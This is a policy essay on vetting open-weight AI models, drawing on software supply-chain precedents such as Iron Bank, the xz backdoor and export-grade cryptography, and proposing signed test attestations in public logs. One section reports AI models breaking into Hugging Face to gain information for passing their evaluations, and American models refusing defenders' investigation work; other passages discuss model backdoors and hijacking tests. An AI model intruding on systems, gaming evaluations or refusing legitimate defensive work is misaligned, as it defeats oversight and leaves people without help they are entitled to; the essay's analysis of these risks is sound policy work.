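The nearest American precedent for a vetted model platform is Iron Bank, a Defense Department repository of software containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run. Engineers harden Iron Bank's containers by removing unnecessary parts and choosing settings that make an attack more difficult. According to its question-and-answer page, Iron Bank has more than 1,000 containers from companies and open-source projects, and is free for contributors and users.

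To get a program listed, a supplier must rebuild its container on a base that Iron Bank supplies. The build can't connect to the internet, so it can't download unexamined components. A company, an open-source community or a government body must support the program. Iron Bank then scans the container, assesses whether it meets the acceptance criteria and gives it a risk score. According to Iron Bank, the Defense Department adapted this score from a community tool developed by the Open Source Security Foundation.

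Users get a compliance finding and a measure of the remaining risk, which is more informative than a single approval. The security gain is hard to quantify. Removing unneeded components gives attackers fewer openings, but scanners mostly detect flaws that have already been reported.

Iron Bank has done little to divide open source because it offers hardened copies of open-source programs without restricting the originals. Developers can keep working in public, and people outside the military can ignore Iron Bank. Iron Bank decides case by case whether foreign organisations can use it, but they can still get the originals elsewhere.

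The method is harder to apply to AI. Iron Bank requires an approved base, much as the strictest model proposals would, but a developer can usually move a program to a new container base and keep nearly all of its code. Moving a fine-tuned product from Qwen to an American base model means training it again. Iron Bank can also rebuild a program from source code, while a platform that received only a model's weights could not recreate them without the training data and a great deal of computing power. The platform could host approved files and rebuild compressed versions, but it would have to accept the original weights as supplied.

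### Attestations and bills of materials after 2021

In 2020 Russian hackers entered federal networks through a tampered update from the software company SolarWinds. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order on software security. Under the rules that followed, companies selling software to agencies had to sign a form attesting that they followed certain secure development practices, such as protecting the computers used to build their products. Agencies could also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

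The form covered a company's practices, not whether a particular product was safe. The rules exempted open-source software that agencies downloaded for free, so volunteers did not have to sign the form. A company that sold a product containing open-source code was still responsible for its own practices, including how it handled that code.

The case for bills of materials became clearer in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source component inside thousands of products. Many organisations did not know where they were running it. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board later reported that one department had spent 33,000 hours responding. A complete bill of materials would have shortened the search but not prevented the flaw.

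In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the attestation requirement. Its director, Vought (2026), called the process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but they can now choose whether to use the attestation form and whether to write contracts that entitle them to a bill of materials on request.

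"Unproven" is fair, since a signature is weak evidence of good practice and the government never showed that the forms had prevented attacks. "Burdensome" is more doubtful. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes for SAFECode, an industry group, that its members did not find the attestation especially burdensome. They were more concerned that it covered only some of the practices NIST recommends. SAFECode's members tend to have mature security programmes, so smaller suppliers may have found it more burdensome.

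The House committees called for an AI bill of materials ten months after the White House had made the software bill of materials optional. The two positions are compatible if agencies ask for the document only where they have a use for it, such as removing DeepSeek from third-party products.

### Europe's lighter duties for open-source stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, covers most software and connected devices on the EU market, not just government purchases. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, draw up a bill of materials and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Most can assess their own products, but some more sensitive products need an outside assessment. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

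The first draft, in 2022, alarmed open-source foundations. The Python Software Foundation warned that it might become liable for products that companies built with its free code, even though it earned nothing from them. After a public campaign, legislators created a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use but do not sell it.

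Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents. They don't have to put the EU's CE conformity mark on the software, and regulators can't fine them for breaking the act. Individual volunteers who contribute code to projects they don't control have no duties under it. Hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as placing it on the market under the act.

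Companies that make money from the product have heavier duties. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the maintainers and, if it writes a fix, share the relevant code. This addresses the risk that fixes stay inside one company or country.

The security gain is still a forecast, because most of the duties don't apply until 11 December 2027. The act defines open source by whether the source code is open, so it is also unclear whether a model with public weights but secret training data would count. Still, the way the act divides responsibility suits AI fairly well. A company that sells a support assistant built on a derivative of Qwen could be responsible for testing it, while a hobbyist who published the derivative would not need a certificate.

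### What distributors missed in xz

Most people get open-source programs through distributions such as Debian and Fedora, whose volunteers and staff select, package and sign thousands of programs. These distributions are a kind of private vetted platform, and several of them shipped a backdoor in early 2024.

The backdoor was in xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools that one overworked volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful contributions in 2021. Other accounts, probably belonging to the same operation, pressed Collin to share control, and Jia Tan became a maintainer with the authority to publish releases.

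Jia Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository, so reviewing only the repository would not have revealed the script. On certain Linux systems, the code altered the program that handles remote logins so that anyone with the attacker's secret key could run commands on the machine. No ordinary test would have triggered the backdoor, because triggering it required the key. The undetectable backdoors for AI models work the same way.

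The usual checks offered little protection against the xz backdoor. Jia Tan was a genuine maintainer with a valid signature, and a software bill of materials would have accurately listed xz 5.6.1. The backdoor caused errors in a memory-checking tool, but a Fedora packager worked with Jia Tan to resolve them without realising their cause.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz backdoor in March 2024 because remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He was not vetting xz, but he could trace the problem to its public files and show others what they did. An engineer could not trace a problem this way by reading a model's weights.

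Distributors did help by delaying new versions for most users. Debian and Fedora try new versions in testing editions first, and the backdoor had not reached Debian's stable edition or Red Hat's main business product. The delay limited the damage even though the review had failed. A vetted model platform could hold new models back from sensitive uses for a few months, while letting developers experiment with them immediately. Banks and power companies would lose some performance but would learn from problems that other users had found first.

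### The Huawei and ZTE comparison

The House chairmen extend their comparison with Huawei and ZTE to drones from the Chinese company DJI. They argue that in each case the response to an early warning came too late. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee date the warning about Huawei and ZTE to a 2012 House intelligence committee report.

Congress ordered a replacement programme in 2020 and initially provided $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, approved costs of about $4.98 billion, so it could pay carriers only around 40% of what they needed. Some carriers said they couldn't finish the work. Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024, twelve years after the intelligence committee's warning.

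This history supports the chairmen's point about delay, because a government that had decided early not to subsidise Huawei equipment in rural networks would have had much less to replace. It gives weaker support to their fear that replacing AI models would be similarly expensive, since DoorDash's estimates suggest that most models are much easier to replace than equipment on towers. A company that keeps its training data and tests can reuse them with a new base model, so the cost of switching depends mostly on how much it has customised the old one.

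Downloaded models also differ in how much access the supplier keeps. Telecoms equipment carries other people's calls and data and relies on its manufacturer for updates, so the manufacturer has repeated chances to interfere. Kaspersky's antivirus software relied on updates in the same way. The developer of a downloaded model has no such chances, but if the model already contains a backdoor, cutting off updates or sanctioning the developer will not remove it.

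Copies and derivatives also make a model harder to trace and remove than a radio. Companies may also have less reason to help, because the carriers had to list their equipment to be reimbursed, while a company that faces only penalties for using a Chinese model has a reason not to look hard for one. To get an accurate count, the government could offer help with testing or replacement to companies that come forward.

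### The conditions under which vetting worked

Examiners did best where a computer could check the answer. According to FedRAMP's encryption policy, NIST's algorithm tests can run automatically on every release once a developer has set them up. File hashes, malware scans and a fixed set of hijacking attacks could work in much the same way for models. Examiners have no correct answer to compare with a model's output when judging whether the model is "trustworthy", so a certificate that promised trustworthiness would give buyers more confidence than the tests could justify.

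Reviewers also had to be able to refuse approval. FIPS laboratories could hold back a flawed module until its developer fixed it, but FedRAMP's reviewers were assessing a Microsoft product that the Justice Department already relied on, which made refusal harder. Agencies often want new models long before a full examination is finished, so early approvals should be provisional and expire automatically. A developer that didn't answer the examiners' questions would then lose its approval without anyone having to revoke it.

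Approval did the least harm to open source where it applied to an extra copy of the software, as with Iron Bank, or to a finished product, as with the European rules for manufacturers. It did more harm where users had to stay on a certified version while the public project kept changing. Vetting bodies can reduce that harm by accepting urgent fixes before recertification and by requiring companies to send their fixes back to the original project.

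People outside the approval process found the two most serious problems, the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG and the backdoor in xz. They could do so because the standard and the code were public, but the official body did not act on the warning about Dual_EC_DRBG for six years. A vetting scheme therefore needs to let outsiders challenge an approval and get a prompt public answer. It also needs to let them access the models, including the ones that fail, since researchers can't check a rejection or learn from it if the weights are removed from every site they can lawfully use.

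## How restrictions divide open-source communities

Researchers can check a model and developers can improve it only while they have lawful access to it. When a rule cuts off part of a community from models or contributors, that part and the rest can start to work separately, even if nobody wants them to.

### How a rule turns into a split

If a US rule stopped American software companies from using Qwen, a company that had built a support assistant on it would have to choose another base model. The company could keep its own data and tests, but much of what others had built around Qwen would become useless to it.

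Adapters are a good example. A language model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. An adapter adds a correction to a matrix W, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A typical adapter for it might need only 131,072, which is why hobbyists can afford to train one. But the correction works only with the W it was trained on. An American model with matrices of another size can't load the adapter, and if the sizes match, the correction would be little better than noise. Hugging Face users have published more than 94,000 adapters for Qwen models, and companies covered by the rule couldn't use any of them.

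Those companies would then redo existing work. They would train new adapters, compress the new base model for ordinary computers and rediscover which settings work. Developers in other countries would keep using Qwen. If either group fixed a faulty template, the other might never hear about the fix.

At first both groups would still use the same file formats and the same programs for running models. But if American maintainers stopped testing those programs with Chinese models, new features would increasingly fail to work with those models, and Chinese developers would have to maintain their own versions of the programs.

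People who lose access have a reason to build substitutes, and a good substitute also attracts users whom the rule never affected. Once each side has products that depend on its own tools, repealing the rule won't quickly reunite the community.

### The arithmetic of a divided pool

In a simple model of a split, 70% of developers and 70% of models are on one side of a border, the rest are on the other, and nothing crosses. Developers on the larger side can reach 70% of the models, while those on the smaller side can reach only 30%. On average, a developer can reach 58% of the original pool (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

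| What crosses the border | Larger group can reach | Smaller group can reach | Average developer can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half of each side's models | 85% | 65% | 79% |
| The larger group's models only | 70% | 100% | 79% |
| Nothing | 70% | 30% | 58% |

An American ban on Chinese models would cut Americans off from those models, while Chinese developers could still get American ones from mirrors and domestic hubs. The United States would bear the whole direct loss.

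The model's biggest weakness is that it counts every file equally. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so a developer could lose access to many of them without noticing. Losing the only good coding model it can afford might matter much more to a start-up. The model also has only two groups, although developers in Brazil or France might keep access to both pools. It leaves out smuggled copies and the possibility that competition between the groups would produce better models later.

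Splitting the community can also delay the discovery of security flaws. Suppose the whole community takes ten days on average to find a certain flaw, and the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of people looking. Working alone, the larger group would take about 14 days and the smaller group about 33. The average across all developers would be 20 days, twice as long as before the split. The average doubles however unevenly the community splits, provided both groups have the flaw and neither tells the other about it. In practice, researchers publish most of the flaws they find, and public warnings cross borders more easily than products do, so the real delay would usually be shorter.

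### Encryption software moves abroad

The export rules that Bernstein and Junger challenged in court also changed where people wrote software. Debian, the volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, kept its encryption programs on a separate server outside the United States. Debian Wiki's *The non-US archive* traces this server to a university in Dresden in July 1997. It later moved to the Netherlands.

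American law let people import encryption but not export it without a licence, so Americans could lawfully download programs from the foreign server. Contributing was riskier because an American who uploaded an improvement might be exporting encryption illegally, and Debian admitted that it did nothing to help US developers comply. The split therefore did more to keep Americans from contributing than to keep anyone from using the software.

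Some development moved abroad altogether. Two Australian programmers wrote SSLeay, the library that OpenSSL grew out of, and the American company RSA later opened an Australian subsidiary and hired them. The Canada-based OpenBSD project produced OpenSSH, now the standard program for logging in to remote servers. In *3DES key-length*, a 2002 mailing-list discussion, one developer wrote that "worldwide distribution of open source crypto originates from outside the US".

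The United States relaxed its rules in 2000. Debian examined the legal position in 2001 and began moving the programs from its foreign archive into its main one, but it didn't release an edition without the foreign archive until June 2005. A few weeks before that release, 29 packages were still in the foreign archive, and only five of them couldn't move. The merger took almost four years, even though Debian had always treated the two archives as parts of one system and nobody was defending the split.

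Users got strong open-source encryption despite the restrictions, and Americans came to rely on OpenSSL and OpenSSH as much as everyone else. The restrictions didn't keep the software from foreigners, and their main effect was to reduce the US government's influence over who wrote it.

### Weak ciphers outlive the rules

The export rules also left a flaw in the web's security that lasted for about 20 years. In the 1990s American companies could generally export browsers only if their encryption was weak. The designers of SSL, the protocol that protected web connections, therefore included deliberately weak "export" options alongside the strong ones. A server that accepted both could serve customers in any country.

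In 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that exploited leftover support for export-grade encryption. The attacker intercepted a browser's request for normal encryption and changed it into a request for the export kind. The server replied with a key of only 512 bits, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they hadn't asked for it. For about $100 of computing, the attacker could work out the matching secret key and then read the connection or impersonate the server.

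*A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports that 36.7% of web servers with trusted certificates still accepted export keys on 3 March 2015, but only 6.5% did a week later. Administrators could evidently have removed support for these keys years earlier, since few customers still needed it.

A second attack, Logjam, exploited a weakness in the protocol itself. Two computers can agree on a secret key using a shared large prime number, and the export rules had limited that prime to 512 bits. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) showed that after a week of preparatory computing for one prime, they needed only about a minute to break each connection that used it. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, that week of computing exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular websites.

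Adrian argues that FREAK would never have existed if the government had lifted the rules before SSL's designers finished their work. The attacks endangered Americans as much as the foreigners whom the rules had targeted. The NSA's public website was vulnerable to FREAK.

The parallel with AI is limited, because the export rules required weak products and a vetting scheme would require sound ones. But a company might keep two models in one product, an older approved model for government customers and a newer one for everyone else. If an attacker could force the product to switch to the older model, every customer would be exposed to its known flaws. Companies would need to remove the older model as soon as the rule requiring it expired.

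### What GitHub's restrictions did to Iranian developers

In July 2019 GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria, Cuba and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. It blocked private projects and paid services but left public projects open. In January 2021 it obtained a US licence to restore full service in Iran.

Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect in *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities*. They collected yearly activity totals for 156,493 users in eight places, four under sanctions and four for comparison. They then followed 5,743 Iranian developers who had joined GitHub before or during the year the restrictions began. About 34% (1,947) stopped contributing while the restrictions were in force, and 3,748 continued. Almost 96% of those who had stopped came back after GitHub lifted the restrictions.

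The 96% figure is much less reassuring than it looks. The sample excludes every user who made no contributions in 2022, so it leaves out Iranians who left GitHub for good in 2019. Nearly everyone in it had either returned or never left. It also leaves out developers who deleted "Iran" from their profiles to avoid trouble.

The 34% figure could overstate or understate the restriction's effect. It leaves out people who quit permanently but includes people who would have taken a break anyway, and the study doesn't report how many Greek or Kenyan developers paused over the same months for comparison. Yearly totals also can't show whether Iranians who stayed worked less with foreigners. The safest reading is that a partial restriction interrupted the work of a sizeable minority of developers, many of whom wanted to return. An outright ban could have done more damage.

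Suspending a contributor can also hurt the people who remain. *In War and Peace* (Kula and Treude, 2022) describes how GitHub's suspension of some Russian accounts that year erased every change those developers had proposed to other people's projects, along with their bug reports and comments. GitHub hadn't warned the projects' maintainers, though it later restored the material. If a model hub deleted a Chinese company's pages in the same way, Americans could lose the public discussions where users had reported faults in the company's models, including models they had already downloaded.

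### RISC-V and Linux

RISC-V is an open standard that defines the basic instructions a processor can execute. Anyone may design a chip that uses it without paying for a licence, so Chinese companies took it up eagerly as the United States tightened its controls on chip technology. The foundation that manages RISC-V was American, and some members worried that politics could disrupt their work, so in 2020 it reincorporated in Switzerland.

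The move kept the RISC-V community together, and American and Chinese companies kept developing one standard as members of the same organisation. It gave American officials less influence over the organisation, but American members were still subject to US law. In 2023 several members of Congress asked the Biden administration to restrict Americans' work with China on RISC-V. If the US government ordered Hugging Face to remove Chinese models, users might similarly try to move the shared pool of models to a hub in a country that both sides trusted, but American companies could still need permission to take part.

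Linux, the operating-system kernel that runs most servers, lost contributors without splitting. In October 2024 a senior developer removed about a dozen people with Russian ties from the list of maintainers, who review changes to particular parts of the kernel. He gave little explanation beyond "various compliance requirements". Another developer later explained that the problem was that people worked for companies under US sanctions. The removed maintainers' code stayed in Linux, and Russians could still download the whole kernel.

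The removals affected a tiny fraction of Linux's contributors, but some of them maintained software for specific devices, and a project can't instantly replace someone who knows an obscure piece of hardware well. The abrupt announcement also left other contributors guessing who might be next, which did more harm than complying with the law required. Russia's digital ministry responded by talking about building an alternative Linux community with friendly countries. Such a community could easily copy Linux's code but would find it very hard to keep up with the thousands of developers working on the original, so the ministry's remark was more a protest than a workable plan.

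Open-source model communities may be easier to split than the Linux community. Kernel developers all work on one program, and anyone who leaves soon falls behind. Model developers already work on many separate model families, so a Chinese group and an American group could stop exchanging work without either abandoning its main project.

### What American companies told Washington

American companies made their case in July 2026, when reports suggested the administration might ban Chinese models. A White House official called those reports "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

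The 22 July letter from 179 firms came from a new lobbying group, the Little Tech Association. The start-up investor Y Combinator is one of the group's founding members and largest funders, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). The firms warned that denying American start-ups models available abroad would "function as a tax on intelligence" while their foreign competitors kept access to everything. This is the situation in the third row of the table, where only one side loses. The group's director asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer", which leaves room for narrow security rules.

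Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the group, predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die". He is probably exaggerating. DoorDash told House investigators that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and a start-up usually has a smaller system to change. But a young company with little cash may not be able to absorb higher prices as DoorDash can.

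The letter cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. The Atlantic Council reports this result without a sample size. The survey counted open-weight models from every country, so it doesn't show how many founders relied on Chinese ones. Founders who use open models may have been more likely to respond, and Y Combinator's companies are younger and more technical than most. The survey also doesn't distinguish founders who use an open model for one minor task from those whose whole product depends on it.

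Spending data gives a much lower figure. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that, among customers of the payments company Ramp that buy AI, 6.1% paid for platforms serving open and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's figure covers businesses of all kinds and would not count a company that runs a free model on its own machines. Both figures could be right if open models are common among new technology companies but still unusual elsewhere. In that case, a ban would affect start-ups most, as their letter claims, and most American businesses would hardly notice it at first.

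A larger coalition signed a second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI. Anthropic isn't on Microsoft's list. The letter doesn't mention China. It argues that open weights lower costs, let customers control their own data and allow many researchers to look for flaws. It concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

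Many of the letter's signatories sell chips or cloud computing, so they make money when customers run open models. That doesn't make them wrong, but a long list of signatures adds little evidence about security. The letter also supports rigorous evaluation and opposes only "premature restrictions", so a company could sign it and still favour published tests or a voluntary certificate.

### The model that helped Hugging Face

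Supporters of open models often cite the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the company's staff investigated with GLM-5.2 after American models refused much of the work. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies the intruders as GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model, which were looking for information to help them pass their evaluations.

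The American models' safeguards had blocked the evidence, including real attack commands, code that exploits flaws and traces of how the intruders had controlled Hugging Face's machines. The company wrote that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy," while its own investigators had to follow one.

Sherman argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left an American company unable to defend itself properly. A ban on using them would have ruled out GLM-5.2, but a federal purchasing list would not have. Neither would a condition on hosts, because Hugging Face ran the model on its own hardware. But it used a version that Nvidia had compressed. A rule that discouraged American companies from adapting Chinese models would still have let Hugging Face download the original, but might have left it without a version that suited its machines.

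The incident is better evidence for keeping a variety of models available than for the claim that only a Chinese model could have done the job. If every model on an approved list had passed the same refusal test, all of them might well have refused the same investigators. An American open-weight model might have worked, and closed-model companies could offer versions with fewer refusals to defenders whose identity they have checked. They would have to check in advance, because a company under attack can't wait a week for approval.

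### China's draft export controls

Chinese restrictions, like US ones, could divide open-source communities. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters have to register certain transfers until the final rules appear, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

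According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft would restrict technology for a large model if its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but qualifies because it ranks in the top ten. Together, the conditions cover most of the Chinese models that have alarmed Washington.

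The draft controls largely spare open models because they don't apply to technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Weights that DeepSeek and Moonshot have posted can therefore keep circulating. That exemption doesn't cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. The controls also exclude access through apps and programming interfaces, so Chinese companies can keep selling their services abroad.

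New open-source releases are in a different position from old ones. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that, according to the commerce ministry, new releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as a company files. This is a light burden for now, but companies would need official permission to publish a finished model, and officials could later slow or refuse licences without creating a new system. Foreign developers who plan to build on next year's Qwen would depend on Beijing to keep the process automatic.

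Within a week of the draft, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had won state approval for global use of their models. Neither company immediately commented, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). If the post is right, Beijing wants leading open models to keep spreading and wants foreigners to know it has given permission.

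Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. That same month, Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI. The research firm Trivium China (2026) thinks Beijing sees the popularity of its open models as a rare chance to bring other countries onto Chinese technology, and will use it for as long as it can. That would explain the generous exemption. It also suggests that the exemption could shrink if Chinese companies took the lead, or if a model became so good at hacking that officials no longer wanted it openly available.

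China has also acted to keep developers and their companies from leaving. The start-up Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and by August Manus was independent again. 荣 describes the case as an important reason for the new controls. The next good model may depend on engineers and unpublished methods that now have more trouble crossing the border, even though published weights were never at issue.

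If the United States also restricted imports, a powerful Chinese model might need approval from Beijing to be exported and from Washington to be imported. Trivium China describes the two governments as restricting the same flow of models from opposite ends.

### National model programmes

Other governments have started paying for their own models. India has given the start-up Sarvam AI computing power to train one from scratch, and South Korea set up the contest in which Upstage had to defend its model's origins. These programmes began before the American export directive of June 2026, but the directive strengthened the case for them because foreign companies learned that an order from Washington could cut them off from Anthropic's best models overnight.

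A national programme doesn't have to divide the open-source community. The Swiss consortium published its weights, data and code, so developers everywhere can use them and examiners can inspect how the model was built. South Korea's rule tends to divide the community, because it made teams train their own weights even where a foreign component would have worked. Korean engineers therefore have to use scarce computing power to recreate parts that already exist.

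The duplication is worthwhile if it gives a country something the shared pool lacks, such as a model that handles its language well. It is mostly waste if many governments fund slightly worse versions of the same general-purpose chatbot. National models would contribute to fragmentation if governments required their own companies to use them, because foreign developers would lose customers and contributors.

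### The case for accepting some division

Advocates of restrictions reply that a shared open-source pool is hardly worth protecting if China increasingly supplies it. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one OpenAI executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, while Nvidia's chief executive said American companies shouldn't fear "excellent" Chinese models. Both companies have money at stake, since OpenAI competes with the Chinese models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

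China's draft controls are the best evidence for the worry about dependence. A start-up that builds on Kimi can keep the version it has downloaded, but it may be counting on next year's version being just as good and available. Beijing could now withhold that version for its own reasons. Unlike Anthropic's customers in June, the start-up wouldn't stop working the next day, but it would gradually fall behind. American restrictions would cause the same loss sooner and with certainty, so this worry is a better argument for building alternatives than for a ban.

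When many people rely on the same component, a flaw in it can also affect all of them. The Logjam attack on encrypted connections was so damaging because most of the vulnerable servers used the same prime number, and more than 170,000 models are now derived from Qwen models. If researchers found a serious backdoor in a popular Qwen base model, communities that used unrelated models would be safer. But unrelated models can share one hub, where anybody can compare them and switch. Developers need independently trained models for this protection, and separating the people who use them doesn't add to it.

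The other reply is that the pool has already begun to divide. China blocks Hugging Face and has its own hubs, OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve Chinese developers, and American agencies are removing DeepSeek. A new restriction would be responsible only for further losses. In the 70/30 example, suppose 80% of each side's models can cross the border today. The average developer can then reach about 92% of the pool. A rule that halved the share crossing the border to 40% would reduce the developer's reach to about 75%, a loss of 17 percentage points. Going from a fully open pool to a complete split would reduce it by 42 points.

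A Chinese developer who can't open Hugging Face can usually find the same weights on a mirror, so the block mostly causes delays and cuts the developer off from discussion with other users. But an American company that faced legal penalties for using a Chinese model would have no comparable workaround.

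## Ways to vet models without closing off the rest

A government can restrict its own agencies to a list of approved models, or give cautious buyers better information about models, while leaving everyone else free to download what they like. The designs below differ in what they protect, who, if anyone, loses access to models, and who has to trust whom. A government could use several together.

| Design | What it protects | Who loses access | Who trusts whom |
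|---|---|---|---|
| Closed platform for defence and critical infrastructure | Systems where a failure would do the most harm | People working on those systems, to unlisted models | Agencies and utilities trust the platform's examiners |
| Public attestations on existing hubs | Buyers who check them | Nobody, unless buyers start refusing untested models | Buyers trust the testers they choose |
| Several accredited testers | Buyers, from one agency's delays or bias | Nobody directly | Buyers trust the accrediting body to expel bad testers |
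| Publicly supported open models | Developers who don't want to depend on foreign suppliers | Nobody | Users can check the published data and code themselves |
| National registry | A government's ability to find out who is responsible for a model | Business users, to unregistered frontier models | Developers trust the government with confidential details |

The registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed could exclude more models than anything else in the table, because companies would have to check that a frontier model was registered before using it. A Chinese developer that did not register its models would lose its American business customers, even if the models had not failed any tests.

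### A closed platform for the most sensitive users

A strict list makes most sense where people can't easily undo a model's mistake, such as in weapons systems or power grid controls. The platform could work like Iron Bank, the Defense Department's repository of hardened software, and supply approved copies of models while the originals stay public. Secret tests also cause less trouble here, because the government is writing them to protect its own systems.

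The platform's best defence against a backdoor would be to limit what models can do while they run. It could keep them off the internet, so that a model with a hidden instruction to leak documents could not send them anywhere, and require a person to approve any action that moves money or equipment. These precautions work even when the examiners have missed something, and they would make just as much sense for an American model.

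Small water utilities have few security staff, so a list of approved models would not help them much. They would need the platform to run the models and offer them as a service. The rule requiring approved models should also apply to particular systems instead of whole companies, so that a power company needs an approved model only in its control room.

### One model through a public log

For everyone else, testers could publish signed results for models that stay on Hugging Face or ModelScope. Suppose a bank wants an agent built on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to sort customers' emails. A laboratory downloads the model, records the hash of every file and runs 300 hijacking attacks, none of which succeeds. It signs a statement listing the hashes, the version of the test, the agent's tools and settings, the number of attacks and successes, the date, and who paid for the test.

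The counts of attempted and successful attacks are more useful than the word "passed". If the 300 attacks are independent and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of hijacking the agent at least once. A bank that saw these numbers might use the agent to sort email but not to make payments.

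The laboratory sends its attestation to a public log that only allows additions. The log's software computes a hash of each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. Outsiders keep copies of earlier final hashes and check that each new version of the log extends the previous one, so the operator can't delete an unfavorable result unnoticed. Proving that a particular entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes.

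Web browsers already depend on logs like this. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued a false certificate for Google. Someone used it to spy on people in Iran. Google's engineers then designed public logs of certificates, and since 2018 its Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that aren't logged. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Z.ai could similarly watch for false claims about its models, and a rival laboratory could try to reproduce any result it doubted.

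Before the bank's servers load GLM-5.2, a program looks up the model's hashes and applies the bank's policy. The policy might require results less than 90 days old from two laboratories, with no successful hijack in at least 300 attempts and no open warning about the base model. GLM-5.2 meets these conditions, so the servers load it. Another bank might accept results from one laboratory, or refuse every model derived from a Chinese one. Neither bank's choice affects what anyone else can download.

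A month later the bank fine-tunes the model on its own emails. The weights change, so the hashes no longer match and the servers reject the new version. The bank can rerun the published test and sign the result for its own use without anyone's permission. If it wants to sell the model, its customers will probably expect an outside laboratory to repeat the test.

### Where the log fails

Logging a statement doesn't show that it is true. If a dishonest laboratory invents a result, other testers can expose it by rerunning the test on the same public weights, which they couldn't do with a closed model. This check depends on someone rerunning the test, which would happen for popular models but might never happen for an obscure derivative.

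Even if nobody lies, developers could also hire several laboratories and publish only the favourable results. Suppose a mediocre model has a 30% chance of passing a test. If five laboratories test it and their results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 83%. To prevent this selective reporting, laboratories could log each test before starting it, so that a missing result would be visible. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule for clinical trials in 2005, after drug companies had withheld unfavourable results.

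Classified criteria would defeat the purpose of a public log. If a model were listed as failing a test that the NSA wouldn't describe, the developer couldn't fix the fault and buyers couldn't judge whether it mattered to them. The government could use such findings on its closed platform and issue a public warning once it could describe the flaw. Some secrecy is still necessary, since developers can train on test questions they've seen. Testers can publish the method, the scoring and the pass mark, and keep the questions secret until they retire them.

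Test results also become outdated. The bank's 90-day limit forces regular retesting, but a new kind of attack might appear the day after a test. Researchers therefore need to be able to add warnings at any time, and buyers' software needs to check for warnings more often than for new results. Very short limits would favour large developers, which can afford to keep retesting.

### Who chooses and pays the testers

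A single vetting agency would be slow, and its results would reflect its government's interests. Several accredited laboratories could share the work, but developers might choose the most lenient one.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would create licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit some AI developers. The audits would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if the developer and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. Hobbyists, universities and most start-ups fall below those thresholds. The draft treats releasing a model's weights as a change that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so the assessment would happen while the developer could still decide not to release them.

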